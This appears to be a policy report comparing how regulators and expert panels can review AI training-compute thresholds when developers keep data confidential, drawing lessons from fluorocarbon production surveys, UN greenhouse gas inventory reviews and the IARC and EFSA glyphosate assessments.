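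Training compute gives early notice but is hard for outsiders to verify. For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the public could only guess whether training compute was above or below 10^26 FLOP until the company's statement in December. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires would not have helped, because they must include details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute.

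The section on the yearly review gives the California Department of Technology no power to demand data. The Department collected evidence through an online form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Submissions were voluntary, and the Department may publish them under the submitter's name. It also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, so developers could not use the form to submit confidential scaling curves.

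Another state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, does receive confidential information. Large developers must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The law does not require the summaries to include compute figures, so the Department might learn little about the threshold even if it saw them.

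California's SB 53 handles redactions better. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. METR negotiated a similar arrangement with Anthropic, but SB 53 makes explaining redactions a legal duty. That duty covers only the documents developers have to publish, none of which has to include training compute.

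An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with the Department's yearly advisory report to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Changing the threshold now requires another bill.

Amending the law could take a long time. The form closed to new evidence on 1 June 2026. If the Legislature passed an amendment in 2027 and it took effect the following January, as SB 53 did after the governor signed it in September 2025, the submissions would by then be 19 months old. If efficiency improved by a factor of 3 each year, developers would have become almost six times as efficient over that period. The Department can still consider newer evidence itself, including the November and December disclosures by OpenAI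 and Anthropic. However, Anthropic only began to recommend 10^25 FLOP in June, which may have been too late for the form.

The first recommendations were therefore still pending in the second half of 2026. In August, California's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed which companies the policy should cover among the choices facing the state.

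A larger change may come from recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He proposed mandatory safety standards and independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to limit the use of AI to build more capable AI. Testers present during training could in principle see compute records that the Department of Technology can't ask for. The recommendations would first need to become law, and the testers would need permission to share what they learned with whoever reviewed the threshold.

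### Scientific assessments for governments

The International AI Safety Report began after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The report summarises existing research and does not recommend policies, so it could include the published estimates of g but not advice on where governments should set a limit.

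The report draws on preprints and companies' own publications as well as journal articles. The field moves so fast that a stricter rule would leave the report badly out of date. The first full edition, in January 2025, put an asterisk beside references published by AI companies, and beside preprints if at least half the authors worked for such companies. The IPCC failed to keep this sort of flag in 2011. The asterisk marks a possible conflict of interest, but not whether anyone can check the data. A company paper with public code would get the same asterisk as one with a loss curve measured on private code.

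Company staff and civil society reviewers also comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change. The review therefore includes people who know some of the confidential figures but are not obliged to share them. If a draft had said that one of Anthropic's models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a reviewer from the company might have known that the figure was too high. The reviewer could not have said so without revealing something Anthropic then kept secret, and the error would have stayed in the report if the reviewer had said nothing.

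The report's chair and writers cannot make a company disclose anything. The 2025 edition noted that companies often share little about their systems, for commercial and safety reasons, and that this makes it harder for others to help manage the risks. The 2026 edition again noted that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

The General Assembly resolution that created the UN's AI panel calls for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Employees of AI companies can therefore join, but no more than two members may share an affiliation or a nationality.

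The resolution does not give the panel power to request data from companies, and it does not require an IPCC-style review open to any qualified expert and every government. The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could help the panel most, but it voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could hardly count on the US government to intervene if a developer refused to share its scaling curves.

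### How the four compare

| Body | Access to confidential data | Who may check its work | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand training compute; other data mainly for compliance | Experts bound to secrecy; anyone may comment on a draft rule | Covered models and any new threshold |
| California Department of Technology | No power to demand it | Legislators, who receive the report | Yearly recommendations and possibly submissions |
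| International AI Safety Report | No power to demand it | Government nominees and invited reviewers | The full report with its references |
| UN panel | No power to demand it | No open review required | Yearly reports and thematic briefs |

Threshold reviewers are expected to hold confidential data. The Commission comes closest, but so far it mostly has legal powers to obtain the data rather than the data itself. California's reviewers can't demand the data and asked not to receive it. The two scientific bodies lack developers' data, as expected, but their review is not fully open. The IPCC lets experts nominate themselves and later publishes their comments, while the International AI Safety Report chooses its reviewers and has not published their comments.

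An expert body advising on an international ban could most easily copy California's approach, which needs no secrecy agreements, but its reviewers would have the same evidence as any outsider. The EU's approach would give them better evidence if governments widened the power to request information so that it clearly covered scaling curves and unreleased models.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it. An international panel of scientists is not a regulator, so it would need its own agreement to obtain the EU's data, and the governments that appointed it would have to decide whether their officials could see the figures too.

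## Fluorocarbon makers' sales data in ozone and climate assessments

Expert reviewers can sometimes work without seeing any single company's figures. From 1976, fluorocarbon makers sent their production and sales figures to an independent accountant, who added them up and released only the totals. Ozone and climate scientists relied on these totals for decades. In a compute review, this accountant would be called a trusted intermediary, an independent party that collects confidential figures and publishes totals or findings.

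### Why scientists needed the figures

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that went into aerosol cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that they destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The damage depends partly on how long the gases stay in the air, which scientists could work out from a simple balance:

yearly release = change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air / lifetime)

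Scientists estimated how much fluorocarbon the atmosphere destroys in a year by comparing the amount released with the amount in the air. They could measure the amount in the air, but they needed the makers' sales figures to estimate the release.

The release estimate had to be accurate because a small error in it would cause a larger error in the calculated atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11. A table in *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade group, puts the worldwide release of CFC-11 in 1981 at 264,000 tonnes. If the air held 4 million tonnes and gained 180,000 that year, the atmosphere must have destroyed the other 84,000, which implies a lifetime of about 48 years. If the true release was 10% higher, the atmosphere destroyed about 110,000 tonnes and the lifetime is about 36 years. The association's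 *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982) acknowledged that good release figures mattered more as the record of atmospheric measurements grew longer.

Companies had commercial and legal reasons not to publish their own figures. Publishing them would reveal a company's market share to its rivals. Competitors who exchange output figures can use them to coordinate production and prices, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Governments were another possible source, and UNEP, the UN's environment programme, asked them for production and use figures after a conference in December 1978.

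### The accountant's survey

Each manufacturer sent a completed questionnaire directly to the association's accountants, Alexander Grant & Company in Washington, who added up the answers. The report for 1981 names 19 current producers, among them Du Pont in the United States, ICI in England, Hoechst in West Germany and Daikin in Japan, but gives no figures for individual companies. It lists their combined production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main CFCs, for every year since 1931. It also divides sales since 1976 into refrigeration, two kinds of foam, aerosols and other uses.

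The breakdown of sales by use mattered because some products leak much faster than others. Du Pont calculated releases from the accountants' totals, assuming that gas in an aerosol can escaped about six months after production. Rigid foam lost 10% of its CFC-11 during manufacture and 4.5% a year for the next 20 years. Aerosols took 57% of CFC-11 sales in 1976 but only 33% in 1981, so estimates based only on production totals would have been too high by more each year. Du Pont had a stake in the results, but it used published totals and described its assumptions, so others could repeat the calculation.

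Nobody outside the companies could check the questionnaires. The accountants wrote that they "made no attempt to independently verify the information". They did ask each company to estimate its own error, and combined the estimates into a margin of about 1.2% on total CFC-11 production since 1931. That margin would not cover false answers or misunderstood questions.

Companies misunderstood one of the categories. The people calculating releases had treated "hermetically sealed" refrigeration as equipment that holds its gas for about 12 years, such as household refrigerators and freezers. US companies put 72 million pounds of CFC-12 in this category for 1976, but the Rand Corporation, a research institute, reported that household refrigerators and freezers had used only 6 million. The Chemical Manufacturers Association concluded that the term could cover other machinery, and moved most of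 the gas to a category with a lifetime of about four years.

The refrigeration error came to light because Rand had studied the equipment itself. An accountant who only added up AI developers' training compute could likewise miss differences in what each developer had counted.

### AFEAS and the minimum number of producers

After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, the main producers formed the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), which continued the survey. Its *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* gives 286,943 tonnes of CFC-11 for 1981, which is the earlier accountants' total converted from pounds.

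The survey expanded to cover substitutes for CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, though both are greenhouse gases. AFEAS's *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1995* covers nine substances, and by 2002 the survey covered 12.

Some substances had so few producers that publishing total production could have revealed individual companies' figures. *HFCs and PFCs* (Campbell, Shende et al., 2005), a chapter of an IPCC special report, explains that anti-trust rules kept production volumes from the public when three or fewer producers made a substance. With two producers, either could subtract its own output from the total to learn the other's. With three, any two could work out the third's by combining their figures.

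The rule allowed production figures only for HFC-134a, HFC-125 and HFC-143a, which each had more than three producers. For the other HFCs, the authors could list the makers and count their plants, but not give their output. They also withheld some details of their forecasts. For HFC-227ea, used mainly in fire protection, they predicted demand of 7,000 tonnes in 2015 but marked the breakdown by use as commercially confidential.

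The missing volumes made emissions estimates less certain. Figures from EDGAR, a separate emissions database, agreed with the chapter's for HFC-134a but differed markedly for HFC-125, HFC-143a, HFC-152a and HFC-227ea. Campbell and colleagues warned that estimates of future emissions had major uncertainties without exact production data. The same rule could conceal even more data in AI, where only a handful of developers train the largest models.

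### From industry totals to the 2005 special report

The IPCC's earlier *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* drew on AFEAS statistics for HFC-134a, then the only HFC with sales large enough to appear in them. The parties to the UN climate convention and the Montreal Protocol later asked for a report on substitutes for ozone-depleting substances that affect the climate. The IPCC wrote it with the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), according to the IPCC's *Technical Summary* (2005).

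Because AFEAS published its totals, authors could cite them without filing a confidential copy under the IPCC's Annex 2. Reviewers could read everything the authors cited, but not the companies' answers behind the totals. The totals resemble the short memo that an AI developer might write to avoid showing its scaling curves, but they were much more useful than such a memo would be, because they covered many companies over decades and readers could compare them with other data.

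Campbell and colleagues used AFEAS figures alongside studies of particular industries and governments' reports to UNEP. Some of the authors knew the industry data well. Archie McCulloch, Paul Ashford and Pauline Midgley had written a paper on CFC-11 emissions that used a market survey AFEAS had commissioned. Their knowledge probably helped the chapter, but they were also assessing methods they had helped to develop.

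The chapter describes the survey's limits. Producers divided their sales by use as best they could, but did not always know how customers used the gas. For example, AFEAS assigned all HCFC-141b sold for foam to closed-cell foam, although some went into foams that release it faster. The survey also did not separate sales in developed countries from sales in developing ones.

The chapter is less clear about which companies took part. Its main text describes them as established in Japan, the EU and the United States, while an appendix adds that their subsidiaries and joint ventures operated in many developing countries. According to both passages, the survey missed producers in countries such as China and Korea.

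### Production outside the survey

The survey had always missed some producers, and the association had to guess their output. It knew Soviet production only for 1968 to 1975, when output grew by 18% a year. Until 1982 the association assumed that Soviet output had grown by 3% a year after 1975, but it then changed the assumed rate to 18%. For CFC-12, the change raises the 1981 estimate for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe from about 43,000 tonnes to 97,000 and lowers the survey's share of world production from 89% to 78%. The association knew that China made both gases but counted Chinese production as zero because it had no reasonable estimate.

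The share of world production outside the survey then grew, because developed countries phased out CFCs first while developing countries continued to make them. Campbell and colleagues compare AFEAS totals with production that governments reported to UNEP for countries outside the survey. Their figures imply that the survey covered these shares of production:

| Substance | 1989 | 1995 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
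| CFC-11 | 89% | 47% | 24% |
| CFC-12 | 79% | 49% | 36% |
| HCFC-22 | 86% | 89% | 58% |
| HCFC-141b | Little production yet | 100% | 83% |

The survey still worked well for HFCs, as AFEAS thought it covered at least 97% of world production in 2002. It worked best for new products that few companies could make. That is mildly encouraging for AI, but a survey can lose coverage quickly once other companies catch up, and efficiency gains would make it easier for them to do so.

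Governments also reported output from the same factories. Their figure for CFC-11 differed from the companies' by about 4% in 1989. For 2002, governments whose producers took part in the survey reported 10,336 tonnes, while the companies reported 6,795. Campbell and colleagues could not tell whether governments had reported too much or companies too little. UNEP's data could not replace the survey because they did not record what buyers used the gases for, and UNEP kept individual countries' figures confidential.

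### Checking the totals against the air

Scientists could also check the figures by solving the same balance for yearly emissions. The air held about 6 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2002. With a lifetime of 45 years, that amount would have fallen by about 133,000 tonnes that year without new emissions. Campbell and colleagues report that the concentration was falling about 60% more slowly than it would have without emissions. The actual fall was therefore about 53,000 tonnes, so people must have released about 80,000 tonnes.

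The chapter puts this atmospheric estimate at 70,000 to 90,000 tonnes. Its own calculation, which added up emissions from each use, came to only 30,000. The gap shows that the chapter's account of where CFC-11 was going was badly wrong. It does not prove that the companies misreported, because the 30,000 figure did not come directly from AFEAS totals.

They suspected that developing countries were using more CFC-11 in products that release it quickly, but that could explain only part of the gap. Governments reported producing about 32,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2002. Even if all of it had escaped at once, adding it to the 30,000 tonnes already counted would have brought the total to 62,000. Old foam and equipment may have leaked faster than the authors assumed, or somebody may have made CFC-11 without reporting it. TEAP later wrote a separate report about the discrepancies.

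The check went better for HFC-134a, where emissions calculated from production and sales data agreed well with concentrations measured at Mace Head, on the Irish coast. Campbell and colleagues call the historical match good, although their sector-by-sector estimate for 2002 was 79,000 tonnes, about a fifth below the atmospheric estimate of 96,000 to 98,000 tonnes.

Adding the gases together hid some of these errors. The chapter's estimate of total emissions, weighted by their effect on the climate, was close to the estimate from atmospheric measurements, even though its figure for CFC-11 was too low and its figure for CFC-12 was slightly too high. A total for all AI developers could likewise look right while the figures for individual developers were wrong.

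### What a training run leaves behind

Long-lived gases mix throughout the lower atmosphere, so scientists can detect emissions from a factory even if its owner never answered a questionnaire. More recently, they have found more CFC-113 and CFC-114 in the air than reported production could explain. Some of the excess may come from unreported production of these gases for use in making other chemicals.

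A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but no one can measure a global total of either, and a data centre's power capacity reveals little about any single run. A company that trained a model in secret and never released it might leave no public evidence of the run.

Anyone with access to a released model can test its capability. But to estimate training compute from capability, reviewers need to know how efficient the developer's algorithms were, which is what they are trying to find out. Ozone scientists had a similar problem. When they calculated a gas's lifetime from companies' release figures, they could not use that lifetime as an independent check on the same figures. But the lifetime of CFC-11 changes little from year to year, so once scientists had a good estimate, they could use it to check later reports. Algorithmic efficiency may improve several-fold in a year, so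 an old estimate would soon be useless for checking new figures.

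## Confidential data in the review of national greenhouse gas inventories

Governments face much the same problem as the fluorocarbon makers when they report greenhouse gas emissions. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), industrialised countries submit a yearly inventory that estimates their emissions from each source, from power stations to rice fields. For many industries the calculation is simply

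emissions = activity × emission factor

where activity is a quantity such as tonnes of product made, and the emission factor is the amount of gas released per tonne. Suppose a country has only one nitric acid plant, which releases 7 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. If the inventory puts nitric acid emissions at 1,400 tonnes, a competitor can work out that the plant made 200,000 tonnes of acid.

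UNFCCC reporting guidelines let countries merge categories when they need to protect confidential business or military information. A merged figure is harder to check, so the international experts who review each inventory may ask for the numbers behind it.

### What countries kept confidential

The UNFCCC secretariat described the early experience in *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003). Between 2000 and 2002, 13 countries claimed confidentiality for some of their data or merged figures to protect them. Six did so for chemicals, six for metals and five for the use of fluorinated gases, for example in making semiconductors. The secretariat considered the amount of confidential data small compared with the other data countries reported.

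It also noted that some countries had let review teams see confidential data during visits, which suggests that others had not. The paper names neither group, so readers cannot tell which inventories the experts could not fully check.

### How reviewers see the data

Governments adopted formal rules later in 2003. Under the UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information*, a country first sends a signed notice explaining the legal basis for its confidentiality claim. The secretariat promises in writing to protect the information. The country then submits it separately from the rest of the inventory, on paper only and clearly marked as confidential. The secretariat's own procedures require staff to lock the papers in a dedicated cabinet, log everyone who takes a document out, and keep the figures out of the emissions database.

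Each review team is small, with two lead reviewers (one from an industrialised country and one from a developing country), at least one generalist, and specialists in sectors such as energy and agriculture, according to the UNFCCC's *Handbook for the Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2018). Governments and intergovernmental organisations nominate the experts, and new reviewers must pass exams. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, reviewers could not review their own country or one that had nominated or funded them.

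All team members sign an agreement to protect confidential information, both during the review and afterwards. They are cleared reviewers, but most of them still don't see the confidential papers. The secretariat normally admits only the lead reviewers and the specialist for the industry concerned, and excludes anyone with a known potential conflict of interest over the data. An official supervises them while they read, and they may not make copies. The type of review also matters:

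| Type of review | Where the experts work | Access to confidential data |
|---|---|---|
| Country visit | In the country under review | If the country agrees, under its supervision |
| Centralised review | Together, with secretariat staff | Under staff supervision |
| Desk review | At home | None |

Even experts who took part in a country visit or centralised review lost access to the confidential data when the week ended, although they still had to write their report. The secretariat found the lack of access in desk reviews tolerable because these took place only in the two years after a country visit. Government delegates were less comfortable with it and, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2003), asked for ways to give experts access when they were neither in the country nor at the secretariat.

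Reviewers may not put confidential information in their reports. The secretariat had proposed that reports mention when reviewers had considered such information, but the code does not require this. In 2005, governments added a more useful rule for reviews under the Kyoto Protocol, which required reviewers to report when they had asked for relevant data that the country had designated as confidential and had not been given access. This was a duty, whereas METR had a right to disclose Anthropic's redactions.

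### How reviewers replaced a withheld figure

A country that understated its emissions could appear to meet its Kyoto limit when it had exceeded it. Decisions that governments adopted under the UNFCCC in 2005 therefore let reviewers replace a faulty or missing estimate with their own, a step called an adjustment. If a country did not provide the data needed to check an estimate, reviewers had to assume that it had not followed the agreed methods, which was grounds for an adjustment.

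The country had a chance to fix the problem first. Reviewers had to send it a list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, and the country had six weeks to respond, which could resolve many disputes. In a 2007 review, for example, Ukraine submitted revised estimates after visiting experts questioned its figures, according to the UNFCCC report, though confidentiality was not the central issue in that case.

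If the problem remained, the reviewers had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment and draft their report. They started with a basic estimate, preferably from the simplest default method in the IPCC's inventory guidelines. They used the country's own data where they could and international statistics where they couldn't. If the default method did not work, they could extrapolate from earlier years or borrow an average from similar countries. Under the guidance, they were not supposed to spend much time searching for national data that the country had not provided.

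They then made the estimate deliberately cautious:

adjusted estimate = basic estimate × conservativeness factor

The factor depended on how uncertain the figure was and whether it was for a year under the limit or for the base year, the earlier year used to calculate the limit.

| Uncertainty of the figure | Factor for a year under the limit | Factor for the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
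| Over 10%, up to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The base-year factors are below 1 because a country with higher emissions in the base year was allowed to emit more later. A cautious estimate was therefore high for years under the limit and low for the base year.

Suppose a country reports emissions of 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from its use of fluorinated gases, but refuses to show reviewers the sales data behind the figure. (The emissions figures in this example are invented.) The reviewers apply the default method to international statistics and get 550,000 tonnes. They multiply this by the official factor for the category, 1.21, to get an adjusted estimate of 665,500 tonnes, which leaves the country 165,500 tonnes less to emit elsewhere under its limit. If the figure had been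 for the base year, the factor would have been 0.82 and the adjusted estimate 451,000 tonnes.

A country could not lower its emissions figure by withholding data. If the reviewers' basic estimate had been 400,000 tonnes, the factor would have raised it to only 484,000. That is less than the 500,000 the country reported, so the reported figure would have stood.

The Compliance Committee, which enforced the Protocol, also took adjustments into account when deciding whether a country could use emissions trading. A country that disagreed with an adjustment could take the dispute to the committee's enforcement branch. Climate Case Chart's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* lists adjustments to Kazakhstan's 2017 submission among the issues in a case about the country's compliance.

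### When withholding could still pay

The factors were fairly mild. For a year in which the limit applied, they moved the estimate to the 75th percentile of its plausible range. If that range was right, there was still a one in four chance that true emissions were higher than the adjusted estimate. A government that knew its fluorinated gas emissions were 800,000 tonnes would have had 134,500 fewer tonnes counted against its limit if it kept the sales data secret and accepted the adjustment.

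Reviewers could use a higher figure if they thought the standard one was not cautious enough, but they had to justify the higher figure without seeing the data. Even the largest standard factor, 1.37, would make little difference to a dispute over algorithmic efficiency, where published estimates differ by much more.

### What happened if the data came out later

After an adjustment, a country could still submit a revised estimate for that year until it submitted its inventory for 2012, the last year of the Protocol's first period. If reviewers accepted the revision, it replaced their own figure. In the example, sales data that supported an estimate of 520,000 tonnes would have reduced the country's total by 145,500 tonnes. A country whose data supported its estimate therefore had a reason to disclose them even after reviewers had adjusted it. Base-year adjustments, however, became permanent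 once the country's total emissions allowance was fixed.

Reviewers could not normally adjust earlier years, but governments made an exception for confidential data. If reviewers eventually saw the data and found a problem, they could recommend adjustments for all the relevant years in which reviewers had been denied access, as long as the earlier reports had noted the denial. Without this exception, a country could have hidden an error until the year was closed.

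The rule also suggests that reviewers did not always make an adjustment as soon as a country withheld confidential data. If they had, there would have been less need to go back and make one later. The delay is understandable for desk reviews, because the secretariat's procedures kept reviewers from seeing the confidential papers.

No later review would have corrected an error in the last year of the period, so governments required a visit or a centralised review of every industrialised country's inventory for that year.

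### Better access and weaker consequences under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement has its own review process for the reports that countries submit every two years. The UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025) replaces the paper copies with an encrypted electronic system. Experts can now see confidential data during desk reviews and keep access until the review ends. They still need a specific reason to see a file and may not keep copies. During a visit, the country can keep the data in its own offices and supervise the experts while they read it.

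The secretariat keeps a register of which countries have supplied confidential information and on what subjects. It does not release the information automatically after any set period. If somebody asks for it after 20 years, the secretariat must first seek the country's consent.

The 2025 procedures also make the consequences of a breach clearer. The 2003 code required the secretariat to warn reviewers about their personal liability but set no penalty of its own. Now a reviewer who breaks the rules loses access immediately, must leave the review and may not take part in future ones. Reviewers have no legal immunity unless the country under review agrees to it. These rules may be enough to protect data on a factory's output, but a ban from future reviews might not deter someone who could sell a leading AI developer's training methods.

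Reviewers must protect confidential data, and they also may not disclose other unpublished information or discuss their findings with outsiders. So an expert who thought the published report was misleading could not explain why in public.

The biggest loss is the reviewers' power to replace a country's figure, known as an adjustment. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement can issue a recommendation or an encouragement, but the 2025 procedures do not provide for adjustments. Showing confidential data to reviewers is also voluntary. Governments have made these data much easier to share, but they have also removed the main penalty for keeping them secret.

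### Why governments could accept the results

Under the Kyoto system, governments had agreed on the methods before any dispute arose. The IPCC's guidelines gave default values for common sources of emissions, and the adjustment rules gave the order in which to try different methods, so reviewers could produce a defensible estimate without a country's cooperation. A compute review would lack this advantage at first, since there is no agreed default for a developer's algorithmic efficiency.

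Governments nominated the reviewers, which probably also helped. Each government was judged by experts from other countries, many of which would go through the same review. This may have made the reviewers lenient at times, but it also made their findings harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders. Governments had also agreed in advance to a penalty for withholding data, while METR had no comparable penalty to impose on Anthropic.

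However, countries withheld figures for only a few industries and reported most of their emissions openly, so even a large error in a confidential category would often have had little effect on the national total. If reviewers of a compute threshold had to replace most of their evidence with cautious defaults, their conclusion would depend mostly on how they chose the defaults.

According to the GHG Management Institute's *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, countries have 15 months to prepare an inventory, and the review finishes a little more than two years after the end of the year the inventory covers. This process would be far too slow for a compute threshold that changes every year.

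Outsiders could read that the experts had accepted an estimate, or that a country had refused access, but they could not repeat the checks because they could not see the confidential production figures. The Kyoto rules partly made up for this by barring the same team, or the same lead reviewers, from reviewing a country two years in a row. A new group of experts could then catch what the last one had missed, but only if the country showed them the data again.

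## Glyphosate: two expert reviews with different rules on company studies

Reviewers of national inventories all follow the same rules, but two reviews of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, followed different ones. Comparing them seems to show how much confidential evidence can change a conclusion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), relies on publicly available evidence. In March 2015 it classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. That November it concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

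The two bodies asked somewhat different questions and interpreted some of the same data differently, so the unpublished studies alone don't explain their disagreement.

### What each body could use

Under IARC's *Preamble* (2006), experts may consider a study of cancer or its mechanisms only if a journal has published or accepted it, or if the data appear in a public report from a government agency. In exceptional cases they may use theses and similar documents that are final and public. When IARC describes how companies make a substance and how people use it, it may also use unpublished sources and ask manufacturers directly. A compute review could not separate production information from the evidence it assesses, because it has to assess how developers train their models.

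IARC's review still included evidence from company studies under this rule. Researchers had published only one long-term rat study of pure glyphosate, so most of the animal evidence came from manufacturers. IARC's experts read about those studies in reports published by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1993 and by a joint pesticide panel of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 2004. They could run new statistical tests on the tumour counts in these reports but could not look up details in the original studies.

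EU law requires the manufacturer to show that a pesticide is safe, so the manufacturer supplies the studies. Germany examined them on the EU's behalf and drafted an assessment, which EFSA and experts from the other member states then reviewed. They had the original study reports and also considered the published literature. EFSA's *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier* compares the evidence:

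| Evidence | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term mouse studies | 2 | 5, including one that EFSA rejected because the mice had a viral infection |
| Long-term rat studies | 6 | 9 |
| Studies of cancer in people | Published studies | The same studies |
| Company studies | Summaries in government reports | Full reports |

EFSA accepted five animal studies that IARC had not assessed. Germany's draft report, which the EU had made public in spring 2014, described these studies, so they were not entirely secret. EFSA criticised IARC for ignoring the descriptions, but the report was still a draft when IARC's experts met.

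IARC's open review also improved the EU's review. EFSA (2015) acknowledged in a fact sheet that IARC had included several studies of cancer in people that were missing from the German draft. Germany later added them.

### Why they disagreed

IARC and the EU's experts had the same studies of people but disagreed about them. IARC called the evidence "limited", meaning that a causal link is credible but chance or bias could also explain the results. Most of the EU's experts called it "very limited" and too weak to justify a cancer classification, though one member state took a view close to IARC's.

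Two American studies show why the evidence was hard to interpret. One compared 650 people who had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, with 1,933 who did not. About 5.5% of the patients had used glyphosate, compared with 3.2% of the others. The second followed about 54,000 pesticide users and found lymphoma in 1.7 per thousand of those who had used glyphosate and 1.6 per thousand of the rest. Critics of EFSA thought the second study was too short for cancers to develop.

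Anyone could read these studies, so the rules on sources do not directly explain the disagreement about them. The rules may have had an indirect effect, because each body's view of the animal evidence influenced how plausible it found a link in people.

The animal studies raised a statistical question. In an invented example, researchers give three groups of 50 mice increasing doses and leave a fourth group of 50 undosed. They find no tumours in the undosed and low-dose groups, one in the middle-dose group and four in the high-dose group. A pairwise test compares the high-dose group with the undosed group. If the four tumours had occurred at random among those 100 mice, all four would have been in the high-dose group about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% cut-off.

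A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If the five tumours had occurred at random among the 200 mice, an increase with dose this strong would have appeared about 0.5% of the time, so the study's result is significant by this test but not by the other.

IARC relied on trend tests. EFSA gave more weight to pairwise tests because the laboratories had designed the studies for them. It argued that reviewers should keep to the planned analysis unless they can justify a change. Critics answered that trend tests are better at detecting an increase in rare tumours. Keeping to the plan stops reviewers from choosing the test that gives the answer they want, but the planned test may be too weak to find a real effect.

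In mice, IARC based its case on kidney tumours in a 1983 study and blood vessel tumours in a 1993 study. EFSA had the same studies but discounted both findings. The kidney tumours became more common only at a dose of 4,841 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which also reduced the animals' weight and altered their livers and bladders. EFSA thought such general toxicity could cause tumours by itself. The number of blood vessel tumours was within the range the laboratory had previously seen in undosed mice.

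The unpublished studies provided evidence both for and against glyphosate causing cancer in mice. EFSA concluded that mouse studies from 1997 and 2009 that IARC had not assessed showed no dose-related increase in kidney tumours, which made the 1983 result look more like chance. EFSA also acknowledged upward trends in malignant lymphoma among male mice in three of its five mouse studies. IARC had assessed none of those three. EFSA rejected one because of the viral infection and considered the lymphomas in the other two spontaneous. If IARC's experts had seen these three studies and applied their trend tests to them, they might have become more confident that glyphosate causes cancer in mice.

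IARC looks for hazards, meaning agents that can cause cancer under some circumstances, even if the risk at current exposure is very low. EFSA also estimates risk. It set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the mice in the 1983 study got nearly 10,000 times that dose. But EFSA's main statement about cancer also had to address hazard, because EU law normally bars any pesticide that regulators classify as a known or presumed human carcinogen. The difference between hazard and risk therefore explains only part of the dispute, mainly why the two bodies treated tumours at very high doses differently.

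EFSA also called IARC's reviews "screening" assessments. IARC's director objected in *Letter from Dr Wild to Bernhard Url* (Wild, 2016) that readers could take the term to mean the reviews were superficial. Although IARC does call its reviews a first step in risk assessment, they can still be thorough.

IARC assessed both glyphosate and the products that contain it, while EFSA assessed only glyphosate. The products contain other ingredients, some of them more toxic than glyphosate. In its fact sheet, EFSA wrote that this distinction "mainly explains" why the two bodies weighed the data differently. It probably explains some of the disagreement about DNA damage, since some tests found damage from products but not from glyphosate alone. However, the disagreement about tumours in animals must have another explanation, because the animal evidence that IARC judged "sufficient" came from studies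 of pure glyphosate, according to its *Q&A on Glyphosate*.

EFSA's press release of November 2015 called the extra studies "one of the reasons" for the different conclusions. In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), the EU General Court quoted that phrase but wrote that both parties attributed the difference to the unpublished studies. EFSA's original wording was more accurate. In 2016 the FAO/WHO panel, which could read full study reports, reached a third conclusion. It found that glyphosate did not cause cancer in rats but could not rule out that it did in mice at very high doses.

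Even with full access to scaling curves, reviewers might disagree about the efficiency factor unless they had agreed beforehand how to calculate it. In Davidson's example, one pair of curves gave three different factors. Reviewers could argue about these much as IARC and EFSA argued about trend tests.

### The argument over secrecy

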